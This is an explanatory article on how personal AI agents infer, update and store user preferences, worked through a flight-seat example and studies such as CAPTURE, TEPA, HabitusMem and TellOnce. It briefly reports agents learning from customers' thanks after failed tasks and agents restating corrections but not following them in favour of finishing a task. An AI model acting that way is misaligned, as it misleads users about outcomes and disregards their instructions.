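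Kongsilp also tried a customer-service task in which customers could read the conversation but couldn't see whether the agent had actually made the change they wanted. In 80% of the attempts that the agent learned from, it had failed but the customer had thanked it. The judge had understood the customers correctly, but the customers didn't know the outcome. A traveller who says "great, thanks" before seeing the seat number is in a similar position. Kongsilp's assistants were learning how to do a task, not what a particular person likes, so the result supports the seat example only by analogy.

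### Ways to break the loop

The most direct remedy is to stop learning from silence. In a later version of Kongsilp's experiment, the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored thanks for trying, vague replies and silence. Four of the five assistants then scored 53–60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 of assistants that learned from the true outcome. The fifth assistant's score collapsed after it learned from a single failure that the user had responded to politely. By day 60 the other four had fallen to 9–22 because clear verdicts were scarce, even though what they learned from was still mostly sound.

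Scarcity and bias would also be problems for a personal agent. If the agent keeps only corrections, it can't distinguish the traveller in the example, who always wants a window, from a user who likes the aisle on 80% of trips and corrects every mistake. Both seem to always want a window, because users have nothing to correct when the agent guesses right. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a related difficulty with chatbots, where users copy only some of the answers they like, so the absence of a copy doesn't mean dislike. An agent needs choices that people would have made whatever it had guessed, such as a seat named in the original request or picked from a map with nothing preselected.

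An agent also needs to know which choices were its own. Chaney and colleagues advise recommender designers to log what the system was doing alongside what users did. In a preliminary test, they found that weighting the data differently during retraining could increase users' enjoyment and make their behaviour converge less. The weighting result comes from simulated recommenders, but the advice about logging applies easily to personal agents. If an agent records that it chose an aisle seat and the user didn't comment, it won't later mistake that choice for the user's request.

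Exploration has more support in theory. Besides the results of Jiang and colleagues, Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender can keep a user's tastes roughly where they started by mixing items at random in the right proportions. This works only if the items are varied enough and the system knows or can work out the user's original tastes.

For purchases, random exploration is expensive and slow. Suppose the agent books a window seat at random on one flight in ten. Over 100 flights, the traveller corrects about 18 of the 90 aisle seats and none of the 10 window seats. This is weak evidence that they prefer windows, because a traveller who disliked windows but corrected them only 20% of the time would still have an 11% chance of making no corrections in ten. Few people take 100 flights in a year, and someone who preferred the aisle would have spent several of them in the wrong seat. Random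 exploration is much better suited to trying an unfamiliar brand of pasta in a weekly shop. For flights, the agent can offer the window seat before it pays.

Showing alternatives in this way brings the user closer to choosing than silently accepting, although people still tend to keep whatever is preselected. It also gives the user a say in the variety they see. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that recommenders usually add variety behind the scenes, where the user can't control it.

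Cahyono tested something similar in language models. The model first listed what the user had to know, without looking at the stored profile, before writing a short answer. Under the strongest pressure to be brief, this cut the share of answers that decided for the user from 60% to 15% in one model, from 40% to zero in another and from 35% to 5% in a third. The models were answering questions rather than making purchases, but an agent could similarly compare the available seats before consulting its memory.

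Designers can also let users see and correct what a system has inferred about them, though some users may choose a narrow profile. In the user study reported in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), people could see and adjust the political and topical interests that a news recommender had inferred. This helped them realise that they were in a filter bubble. Most then received less extreme news, but some moved further towards an extreme, and many who moved to the centre ended up with a less politically diverse selection.

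The remaining option is to ask the user again at intervals. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) offers some indirect support. It extends the model of Jiang and colleagues and finds that random fluctuations in a user's interests don't stop the feedback loop, but occasional partial or complete resets of an interest limit how far the loop can grow. These resets change the user's interest, whereas asking again resets the agent's estimate of it, so the benefit of asking again is only an inference.

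The case for asking rests more on the arithmetic of the example. Giving more weight to recent feedback, as *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends, wouldn't help the traveller, because four-fifths of the recent log is also silence. It would help to ask, "I've been booking you aisle seats. Do you still want them?" The agent could ask this after a run of bookings in which it chose the seat and got no feedback, since that is when its record looks most consistent but contains the least information.

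## How can an agent tell a one-off exception from a lasting change?

An agent usually can't be sure from one request whether the user is making an exception or has changed their mind, but it can estimate how likely each is. The estimate depends on how often the user changes preferences, how often they make exceptions, and how well each explanation fits the request. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives, combines these factors.

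### The flight example in numbers

Suppose the traveller has preferred the aisle until now. On each trip there is a 2% chance that their preference has just changed for good, a 10% chance that they have a special reason to care about the seat on that trip, and an 88% chance of neither. Travellers whose preference has changed ask for a window 90% of the time. Those with a special reason do so 50% of the time, since some reasons, such as a tight connection, favour the aisle. The rest ask for a window 2% of the time, by mistake or on a whim. These numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

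The fourth column of the table is the chance of each explanation multiplied by the chance that it would produce a window request. These entries add up to 8.56%, and the last column is each entry divided by that total.

| Explanation | Chance before the request | Chance of asking for a window | Product | Chance after the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting change | 2% | 90% | 1.80% | 21% |
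| Special reason | 10% | 50% | 5.00% | 58% |
| Neither | 88% | 2% | 1.76% | 21% |

The request makes a lasting change about ten times as likely as it was before, but a special reason is still the best explanation.

Suppose the traveller asks for a window on the next trip too. Unlike a special reason, a lasting change carries over from one trip to the next. Before the second request arrives, the agent should therefore put the chance of a lasting change at 22.6%, which is the 21.0% from last time plus a 2% chance of a new change in the other 79.0% of cases. The chance of a special reason is 7.9%, and the chance of neither is 69.5%. Multiplying these three chances by the same request rates as before gives 20.3%, 3.9% and 1.4%, which add up to about 25.7%. The probability of a lasting change is now 20.3 ÷ 25.7, or about 79%.

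The agent should base the next booking on the chance that the traveller will ask for a window again. On these assumptions, that chance is 26% after one request and 73% after two, so the agent should keep the aisle as its default after the first request and switch after the second. If the traveller chooses the aisle on the second trip instead, the chance of a lasting change drops to about 3%. The 3% figure applies only if the traveller actively chooses the aisle, because silence about an aisle seat the agent booked is much weaker evidence.

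Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, write the same calculation for any preference that can change between interactions:

bₜ(zₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | zₜ) ∫ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(zₜ₋₁) dzₜ₋₁

Here *z* is what the user wants, *o* is what the agent observes, and *b* is the agent's belief about *z*. The integral takes the old belief and allows for a change in what the user wants since the last interaction. The term in front of it weighs the new observation. Lu and colleagues use the formula only to guide design, because computing it exactly over conversations in ordinary language is intractable. They train a language model to write down each belief with its scope, so that an order for oat milk "for this delivery only" doesn't affect later orders.

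After twenty aisle seats and two window seats, an agent that assumed a fixed taste and counted past choices would expect a window seat on 2 trips in 22, or 9%. The calculation above, which allows for change, gives 73%.

### How much depends on the assumed rates

The next table changes one assumption at a time and adjusts the chance of "neither" where necessary.

| Assumption | Chance of a lasting change after one request | After two in a row |
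| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 21% | 79% |
| Lasting changes are twice as common (4%) | 35% | 89% |
| Special reasons are rare (2%) | 38% | 95% |
| Special reasons are common (30%) | 10% | 42% |
| Travellers who have changed their mind ask for a window only 20% of the time | 6% | 19% |

Two requests for a different seat would justify a new default for a traveller who seldom makes exceptions, but not for one who often does. An agent can learn from a user's history how often they make exceptions. The rate of lasting changes is much harder to learn, since one person may change their mind about aircraft seats only once or twice in a lifetime, so the agent would probably have to estimate it from other users' data.

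The last row describes someone like the quiet traveller who corrected only one unwanted aisle seat in five. If people rarely speak up when they have changed their mind but often do when they have a special reason, most of the requests an agent receives are for exceptions.

The calculation also assumes that special reasons arise independently on each trip. This is wrong for a holiday's return flight if the traveller wanted a view of mountains that are visible in both directions. If the special reason is certain to carry over and nothing else changes between the flights, the probability of a lasting change after two requests is only about 39%. Even ten requests can be weak evidence of a new general preference if they all come from night flights.

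A user's wording can matter more than how often they ask. Suppose one in five travellers whose preference has changed say "from now on" when they ask for a window seat, compared with one in a thousand of the others who ask for one. A single request with those words then has about a 98% chance of reflecting a lasting change. "I'd like to see the Rockies" should sharply lower the estimate.

Language models don't reliably do this kind of updating without specific training. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that, without it, they often fall back on simple rules such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that models can learn such reasoning from examples and apply it in new areas. But that research and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language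 Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) use the same flight-recommendation task, in which the user's preference stays constant, and learning a fixed preference is easier than noticing that one has changed.

Language models may also be unreliable at updating over long periods. In *BayesBench* (2026), models had to infer which of four types of film viewer had produced a series of 50 ratings. They picked up useful information but were less accurate than the exact calculation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates moved further from Bayes' rule as an interaction went on. A personal agent could avoid some of these errors by using the language model to interpret the request and ordinary code to do the arithmetic, but the code would still need reasonable rates as inputs.

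### Standard methods for tracking drift

Engineers who build systems such as spam filters have a similar problem called *concept drift*, in which the pattern a system has learned stops holding. *Active Weighted Aging Ensemble for Drifted Data Stream Classification* (2021) distinguishes sudden drift, incremental drift that moves steadily from the old pattern to the new one, and gradual drift in which the two alternate for a while. Most standard methods control how quickly the system forgets, rather than assigning a probability to each explanation.

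A **sliding window** keeps the most recent observations and drops the rest. For seats, the agent could default to whichever seat the traveller chose most often on the last few trips. The table shows how this would work for travellers who still prefer the aisle. Under the original assumptions, they ask for a window seat on about 7% of trips, or about 17% if special reasons are common.

| Recent choices counted | Window choices in a row needed to change the default | How often exceptions alone make "window" the default | The same, if special reasons are common |
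| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 7% | 17% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.4% | 7% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 21 | 11 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

An agent that counts only the latest choice adapts immediately but turns every exception into a rule, like a learning thermostat that builds a schedule from one cold evening. An agent with a window of 21 choices almost never makes that mistake, but a traveller who flies six times a year would need nearly two years to change the default. *Online Learning With Adaptive Rebalancing in Nonstationary Environments* (2020) notes that large windows suit gradual drift and small ones suit abrupt drift, so the right size depends on which kind of change comes next. *DriftSurf* (2020) adds that windows reduce accuracy when nothing has changed, because the system discards data that is still useful.

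**Exponential forgetting.** Old observations fade instead of dropping out all at once. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) uses a rule of this form:

new estimate = γ × latest observation + (1 − γ) × old estimate

Suppose a window choice counts as 1, an aisle choice counts as 0, and the record so far contains only aisle seats. If γ is 0.2, successive window choices move the estimate to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, so the default changes on the fourth, when the estimate passes 0.5. If γ is 0.6, a single exception changes the default, and if γ is 0.05, it takes 14 window choices. Because γ sets both how fast the agent adapts and how much it overreacts, improving one makes the other worse.

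With **change-point detection**, the system keeps its current model until a statistical test indicates that something has changed. One approach compares an older "reference" window of data with a recent one. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes this approach and ADWIN, a method that chooses the window size automatically. Another approach monitors the system's error rate for a rise. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), some detectors also have a lower warning threshold, at which the system starts monitoring more closely but doesn't yet change anything.

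A warning stage would suit the seat example. If a traveller who prefers the aisle asks for a window on 7% of trips, one request is not unusual, but the chance of two in a row is only about 0.5%. The agent could treat the first request as a warning, keep the aisle as its default and show both seats on the next booking. But detectors can't separate a new pattern from noise until it has stayed stable for a while, and they may work poorly when the change is gradual or the old pattern returns. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) argues that accurate detection is possible only in retrospect, and that considerable uncertainty can remain even then.

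*DriftSurf* describes using two models, one trained over a long period and one trained on a recent window. An agent could likewise keep a long-term and a recent estimate of the traveller's seat preference and see which better predicts the next few choices. This would let it test the new preference without discarding the old one.

An agent can also keep a separate model for each context. Suppose a traveller has taken 18 daytime flights, all in aisle seats, and six night flights, five of them in window seats. An agent that counts all the flights together would see window seats on only 21% of them and recommend the aisle, which is wrong for most night flights. A change detector might raise an alarm whenever several night flights come close together, even though the traveller's preferences haven't changed. Separate counts for day and night solve both problems, but leave less data for each context.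 Splitting those 24 flights by time of day, purpose and whether the traveller is alone gives eight groups averaging three flights each.

These methods come from fields where data is plentiful, and some personal services have that much. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built test profiles from anonymised social-media activity, averaging more than 4,000 events per user over 30 days. It treated isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as possible changes. Each explicit event, such as a like, counted as one point, and each implicit event, such as lingering on a post, counted as half a point. To enter a profile, a long-term preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit or 50 if it was implicit. Short-term interests needed only 3 points, because they have less time to build up evidence.

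Someone who flies six times a year would need more than three years to make twenty deliberate seat choices. Even with rich histories, the eight AI configurations in the study scored only 57–80% at tracking changes in preference and 45–60% at handling short-term preferences as they came and went. So an agent booking flights has to learn more from each request, including its wording and circumstances.

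### CAPTURE: revise the preference or narrow it?

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, combine several of these ideas in a memory system for personal agents. They tested it on four kinds of case:

- **Abrupt:** a single event replaces the old preference.
- **Gradual:** the preference shifts over three to five pieces of evidence.
- **Recurring:** the user switches two or three times between preferences that have both held before.
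- **Context-switching:** two preferences hold at the same time in different areas. For example, a user may want brief answers for daily team meetings and detailed ones for design reviews.

The last case isn't drift in the ordinary sense, because the user still wants both things.

When new evidence arrives, CAPTURE can keep the old belief, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular context, revise it, set the new claim aside until more evidence supports it, or ask the user. A memory that can only keep or overwrite beliefs has no good way to record that a user prefers aisle seats by day and window seats at night.

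CAPTURE also weakens different kinds of belief at different speeds. It keeps lasting preferences in a stable layer with a basic decay rate of 0.01 per day, preferences tied to a project or area in a contextual layer with a rate of 0.1, and the goals of one session in a transient layer with a rate of 0.5. Before a learned adjustment, a belief that has had no new support for nine days keeps about 91% of its strength in the stable layer, 41% in the contextual layer and 1% in the transient layer. When Hossain and colleagues let the system learn the three rates, the rates converged towards a single value and results got worse.

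Overwriting a stable belief takes at least two confident statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in the same session. One unexplained request for a window seat would therefore leave a preference for aisle seats in place. The decay rates might suit flights less well, because two months without flying would reduce even a stable seat preference to about 55% of its original strength, although nothing suggests the traveller has changed their mind.

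The researchers created 480 synthetic users with five episodes each and kept 96 of those users (480 episodes) for the final test. One of their measures, *regret*, is how much worse a system's top-ranked response is than the best available response, given what the user now wants. They compared CAPTURE with a memory that favours recent statements and one that replaces an old preference whenever a new claim contradicts it.

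| Kind of case | Favour recent statements | Replace on contradiction | CAPTURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abrupt | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Gradual | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Recurring | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Context-switching | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

For abrupt changes, following the latest statement worked as well as CAPTURE, but CAPTURE did better when the old preference was still relevant. Another appendix of the paper gives CAPTURE's regret for recurring changes as 0.27, so small differences here deserve some caution. In context-switching cases, CAPTURE narrowed the old preference 71% of the time, compared with 4% for the memory that replaces old preferences when they are contradicted.

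Reacting to everything also causes false updates. The recency-based memory followed 85.7% of real changes, slightly more than CAPTURE's 83.5%. But it also accepted 41.2% of the sarcastic remarks, typing errors and weak hints that should have changed nothing, while CAPTURE accepted 8.9%. Much of this improvement came from training on labelled examples. A simpler system with the same training but no separate layers followed 82.1% of real changes and accepted 12.4% of the false ones. CAPTURE mostly missed changes that users had only hinted at.

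Independent annotators labelled 720 events from the test and agreed with the benchmark's choice of action 83.6% of the time. People who read the whole exchange may still disagree about whether a remark calls for a narrower rule or a new one, which limits how much readers can trust the exact scores.

Hossain and colleagues also recruited 40 people to use an assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, participants labelled the preferences the system had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. The researchers then replayed the histories to each memory system and compared its responses with those of an assistant without personalisation. CAPTURE's responses won 67.5% of comparisons, against 63.0% for the memory that replaces an old preference when a new one contradicts it and 60.5% for the one that favours recent statements. CAPTURE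 is also designed to keep corrupted memories from influencing the agent, so its overall win rates measure more than its handling of changed preferences.

Asking was easier in the replay than it would be in practice, because the participant's stored label gave CAPTURE a correct answer whenever it asked. Three weeks is also too short to observe many lasting changes of mind. The study suggests that the advantage extends beyond synthetic users, but the lead over the better of these two simpler memories was only 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 8.

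### Persist, use once, verify or ask

An agent's choice can also be simpler than CAPTURE's six actions. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, created the Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark to test whether a language model knows what to do with a possible memory when a later task comes up. The model sees the original exchange, the information taken from it and the new task. It then chooses one of four actions:

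| Action | When it is right | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persist | The information is meant to last | The user always prefers dark mode and is setting up a new workspace |
| Use once | It belongs to one task or period | The user wanted APA citations for one report and is now preparing another |
| Verify | The outside world may have changed | A restaurant was open tonight, and the user wants to rely on that next month |
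| Ask | Only the user can settle what they meant | The user says "make it like last time", and several earlier items fit |

An agent can verify facts, such as whether the airline has a window seat available, but only the traveller can tell it whether they want one every time.

The main test has 70 items, of which 18 call for persisting, 22 for using once, 18 for verifying and 12 for asking. Li and colleagues tested two Claude models and two small models that run on a local computer. They first gave each model only definitions of the four actions, then added either five rules or four worked examples. In a separate condition, the model had to call a tool, such as one that writes to memory or one that asks the user a question.

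| Model | Definitions only | With rules | With examples | Tool call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 86% | 76% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 84% | 81% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 63% | 77% | 34% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 63% | 73% | 71% | 16% |

With definitions only, Haiku identified 6 of the 22 one-off cases. With the rules it identified 18, so some of its mistakes may have come from a lack of guidance on how cautious to be. The rules told models to prefer the weaker commitment when it was still unclear whether a change should persist. Li and colleagues assume that a wrong lasting memory does more harm than an unnecessary question, though they didn't measure the harm from either.

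All four models were less accurate in the tool-call condition than in the definitions-only condition, and the drop was statistically significant for all but Haiku. Gemma wrote to memory on 41 of the 70 items, although only 18 called for it, and never asked the user anything. Haiku never chose "use once" correctly. Li and colleagues caution that the prompts also differed in wording and in the role they gave the model, so the tool format may not have caused the whole drop. Still, a model that can label a request as temporary won't necessarily treat it that way when it has a memory tool.

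The test's items fall into seven categories, such as stable preferences and one-off corrections, and someone who always gave the usual answer for an item's category would score 80%. The models didn't see the categories, but they may have picked up on similar regularities, which could account for part of the top scores. The test also leaves out the strongest models available in late 2026.

In a smaller set of 36 items from real chatbot conversations, 21 called for using the information once and seven for keeping it. Always answering "use once" would have been right 58% of the time, and neither Qwen nor Gemma beat that under any prompt. The sample is too small to estimate the rates in the flight calculation, but it fits the idea that an agent should start by assuming an unusual request is temporary.

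### Putting things back afterwards

An agent can recognise an exception and still make it permanent by failing to undo its change. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks with requirements that the user hadn't stated but the agent could discover. In one example, a user asks the agent to reduce on-screen motion while they edit a video. The calendar shows that the session ends in two hours, but agents turn on the setting without planning to turn it off.

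The agents made no such plan in 64% of time-limited requests, a pattern that appeared across ten models. In a related group of tasks, they temporarily changed something the user had set up and failed to restore it in 58% of cases. One user wanted fewer distractions while reading, and agents switched off the ocean sounds the user had been playing but didn't switch them back on.

These percentages come from an analysis of 156 runs in which models met some requirements and missed others, so they probably overstate how often agents forget across all tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also selected tasks that at least one leading model failed. An agent should restore a setting only if the request or its context implies a time limit. If a user says only "turn off background sounds," the agent should leave them off.

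Agents also tended to make broader changes than necessary. When a user wanted to read small print on a map, some agents enlarged the text across the whole phone instead of opening the magnifier. On the relevant tasks, agents chose a global setting over a narrower tool 43% of the time, and the researchers saw this pattern in four models.

The same thing could happen with the window seat. To book it, an agent might change the saved seat preference in the traveller's airline account from aisle to window. Even if the agent's own memory still listed the aisle as the standing preference and today's request as an exception, the airline would assign a window seat on the next trip. Choosing the seat for this booking alone avoids the problem because it leaves the saved preference unchanged.

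## How should a preference be recorded, limited and cancelled?

Suppose the agent has correctly judged that the window seat to Denver is a one-off exception. It still has to store the request so that it goes back to booking an aisle seat on the next trip. If the traveller later switches to windows for good, the agent has to stop using the aisle preference without losing the other information it has stored. Whether it can do these things depends on how its designers built its memory.

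### Four ways to remember a seat

The simplest design is an append-only log, where the system adds every new observation and removes nothing. The log is an accurate history, but the agent has to work out what twenty notes about aisle seats and one about a window mean for today's booking. A last-write-wins memory keeps a single value for each topic and replaces it whenever a new one arrives. It handles changes of mind well but can't store an exception alongside the usual preference.

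Many systems instead have a language model condense the notes into a summary and rewrite it from time to time. A summary such as "Usually sits on the aisle but sometimes likes a window" is short, readable and true, but it doesn't help much with the next booking. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, warn that summaries can also drop the sources behind a claim, which makes the claim hard to check or undo later.

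A structured record stores the claim with its evidence, scope, status and end date. The table compares the four designs on the flight example.

| Design | Memory after the Denver trip | Next booking | Next booking if the user then says "windows from now on" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Append-only log | Twenty aisle notes and one window note | Aisle | Uncertain, because the aisle notes are still there |
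| Last write wins | "Window" | Window | Window |
| Rewritten summary | "Usually aisle, sometimes window" | Probably aisle | Depends on how the model rewrites it |
| Structured records | "Aisle", plus an exception that has ended | Aisle | Window |

Structured records do best in this example only because it assumes that the agent understood the Denver request correctly. If an agent mistakes an exception for a lasting change, it will store that mistake in a structured record too.

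### Why an outdated memory can be worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether too much memory is harmless because an agent can ignore what it doesn't need. It used simple programs that had to choose the right tool for a series of tasks. The environment accepted one tool for a while, then switched to another without notice. After each task, the program learned whether its choice had worked. The researchers ran 50 series of 160 tasks with each kind of memory.

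| Memory | Success rate after a full reversal |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31% |
| Append-only | 21% |
| Last write wins | 21% |
| Clear everything after a failure | 80% |
| Clear everything at exactly the right moments | 81% |
| TEPA, which retires only the contradicted record | 95% |

A program without memory had to guess and was sometimes right, while one with an append-only memory kept finding and following old notes about the tool that used to work. Better search wouldn't help, because an outdated note about seats is as relevant to a seat booking as a current one.

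According to Zhou and colleagues, an append-only memory does worse than no memory if ξη > *b*, where ξ is the probability that the agent sees the outdated record, η is the probability that it follows the record, and *b* is the improvement that the still-valid part of the memory brings over having no memory. If an agent sees an old note about aisle seats on 80% of bookings and follows it 90% of the time, ξη is 0.72, so the rest of its memory would have to raise its success rate by at least 72 percentage points to compensate.

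The poor result for last-write-wins is more surprising, since overwriting old values should solve the problem, but in this test the memory saved a tool only after it had worked. Once the environment switched, the old tool failed every time, so the program had no new success to overwrite it with. A personal agent that updates its memory only from bookings the user approves could get stuck in the same way, because it never books the window seat the user would have approved.

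When new facts arrive as plain statements, overwriting works well. On a separate test of that kind, last-write-wins and TEPA both answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for the append-only memory. So when a user says "windows from now on", the memory only needs to replace the old value.

TEPA stores each piece of evidence as a key, such as "seat preference", and a value, such as "aisle". It counts the later observations that support the value (*s*) and those that conflict with it (*f*), and estimates the chance that the value still holds as

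(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

TEPA retires a record if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the value's recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. The recent rate matters most for a long-standing preference. After twenty aisle seats, it would take 49 window seats to bring the overall estimate below 0.3. If "recent" means the last three choices, two window seats among them would be enough to retire the record.

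A retired record goes into an archive, where the agent no longer finds it during ordinary tasks. The user or developer can still inspect it, and the system can restore it if the old value starts to work again. TEPA beat the methods that cleared everything because it removed only the outdated record. Most of its remaining errors came in the first few tasks after a reversal, before enough contrary evidence had built up. When the researchers switched off retirement, the success rate fell back to 21%.

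TEPA's results were weaker on a test involving user preferences. After a full reversal, agents with append-only memory succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for agents with no memory and 87% for agents using a version of TEPA that tries out new records before using them. Over the whole test, the results for that version and for no memory were statistically indistinguishable. Retiring old preferences prevented many failures, but keeping the remaining memory brought no measurable benefit over having none.

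The method also depends on choosing the right key. If the key is "seat preference", a window seat on a night flight conflicts with the aisle preference and counts towards retiring it. The narrower key "seat preference, daytime flights" avoids the conflict. Zhou and colleagues used fixed rules to produce the keys in their tests and acknowledge that producing them is harder when people talk freely.

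### A record with an exception and a replacement

A good record must therefore state where the preference applies. The table shows how an agent might store the traveller's seat preference, an exception to it and its replacement three months later.

| Field | Standing preference | Exception | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Aisle seat | Window seat | Window seat |
| Evidence | The user chose the aisle four times when a window was available (15 seats chosen by the agent don't count) | "Window seat, please", 9 March | "Window seats from now on", 8 June |
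| Scope | Daytime flights, as there are no night flights on record | The outbound trip to Denver on 12 March | All flights, as the user named no limit |
| Status | Active until 8 June, then replaced | Expired | Active |
| End | No fixed date; ask again after ten bookings in which the agent chose the seat | On arrival in Denver | No fixed date; ask again on the same terms |
| Permission | Choose a seat at no extra cost | Same | Same |

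On 9 March the aisle preference stays active, but the window-seat exception overrides it for that one trip because the exception has a narrower scope. The agent doesn't have to switch back afterwards. The exception's scope is the trip, not the flight number, so the window request still applies if the airline cancels the flight and the agent rebooks the traveller for that afternoon.

After 8 June, the agent keeps the aisle record but no longer uses it. Keeping it can help because the twenty old bookings are still in the traveller's inbox. Without a note that the preference has changed, a background process that reads old email could infer the aisle preference again.

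Lu and colleagues' HabitusMem uses records with the first four of these fields, but writes them for each request instead of keeping a finished set between tasks. A small language model reads the user's history and the request together, writes the relevant records, and passes them to the agent. A flight request would bring up the seat preference, but a restaurant request shouldn't.

Its status field distinguishes *superseded* preferences, which newer ones have replaced, from *retracted* preferences, which the user has asked the assistant to stop using but which may still be true. In one test case, a user says "Please forget that I love modernist architecture more than colonial styles" and later asks for buildings to study before a renovation. Three of the four possible answers bring the preference up again in different words. Lu and colleagues argue that recording the retraction helps the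 agent recognise and avoid all three, whereas an agent that had deleted the preference wouldn't know what to avoid. For users who also want the content gone, some of the training examples record the topic to avoid but not the preference itself.

On a multiple-choice test of personalised answers, HabitusMem scored 54% with one agent and 48% with another, both about five points above the best competing short memory. Agents given the whole history scored higher, at 57% and about 52%, but had to read nearly 32,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 500 for HabitusMem's records. On tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, agents with HabitusMem succeeded in all four attempts on about 13% of tasks, roughly the same as or slightly better than agents with the full history.

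The structured fields account for only a small part of this. When the researchers trained a version that wrote the same claims as plain text, accuracy on the multiple-choice test fell by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. On the practical tasks, one agent succeeded in all four attempts more often with plain text (17% against 13%). Selecting what mattered for the request made a much bigger difference. Without the request, accuracy dropped to about 40% and 34%.

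An agent may also ignore a preference's status even when it is recorded correctly. Lu and colleagues wrote ten short histories in which a user retracted a preference. HabitusMem marked the retraction in all ten, but one agent answered correctly in only one case and the other in two. When a new preference had replaced the old one, both agents were right nine times out of ten, presumably because the record gave them a new preference to follow. When a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, and the user was alone, one agent was right ten times out of ten and the other twice.

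The retraction result suggests that the agent should rarely see cancelled preferences, although ten cases per condition is a small sample. Ordinary code can remove them before the language model reads the memory, as in TEPA. The exception is a retraction like the architecture one, where the agent needs to know what to avoid. In that case, separately checking the finished answer would be safer than trusting the agent to read the label.

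### From a correction to a rule the agent follows

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) add checks of this kind in *TellOnce*, a system for coding agents and other assistants. They first measured how often agents repeat a mistake that the user has already corrected. In about two months of one person's work with coding agents, they found 142 cases in which an agent violated a correction. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, covering things like cleaning up temporary files, and gave the tasks to six models.

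| What the agent had | Checks passed |
| --- | --- |
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Scoped rules with explicit checks | 70.1% |

Agents broke the rule almost half the time, even when they could see it. Some repeated the rule in their plan but didn't follow it, and others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Checks helped considerably, but agents still failed to meet about 30% of the preferences. All the corrections came from one user.

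TellOnce turns a correction into a checked rule in five steps:

1. It examines each user message for a correction that might apply again. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what "that" or "the other one" refers to.
2. It decides whether the correction should last and where it applies, for example to all tasks or to one project. Instructions for a single task don't become lasting rules, and a correction with unclear meaning or scope doesn't become active.
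3. It compares the new rule, including any conditions and exceptions, with the existing ones. It can then reuse, revise or replace an old rule or add a new one. It removes a rule only if the user explicitly withdraws it.
4. It prepares a check. Ordinary code can test simple rules, while a language model judges those that need interpretation. If no reliable check is possible, a clear rule stays on as guidance.
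5. In later tasks, it selects the relevant rules and checks the agent's work against them. It can block an action or ask for a revision, up to a limit.

A request for "a window seat this time" would stop at the second step because it concerns one task. "Window seats from now on" would go through all five steps, and the resulting check could simply compare the seat letter with the aircraft's seat map before the agent pays. The system also tells the agent that the user's current instructions override stored rules, so a later request for an aisle seat shouldn't fail the window check.

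Before using a check, TellOnce generates examples of behaviour that follows the rule, breaks it or falls outside its scope. For the window rule, a train booking would be a useful example outside the scope. A separate call to a language model labels the examples without being given the intended answers. The check becomes active only if these labels match the intended answers and the check gets every example right.

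The researchers then tested the whole system with three simulated users, who corrected the agents during a learning period. After that, the memory stayed fixed and the agents received no more corrections. The table shows how often the agents' work violated at least one of the user's preferences on ClawArena, a set of tasks in changing information environments, and on MemoryArena's travel-planning tasks. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

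| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

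The agents completed their tasks about as well as before. On ClawArena, checking and revising the work accounted for 15 to 16 points of the improvement over giving the agent the same selected rules as text. In travel planning, it accounted for less than three points. For a preference like seat choice, then, most of the benefit probably comes from storing a clear rule with the right scope.

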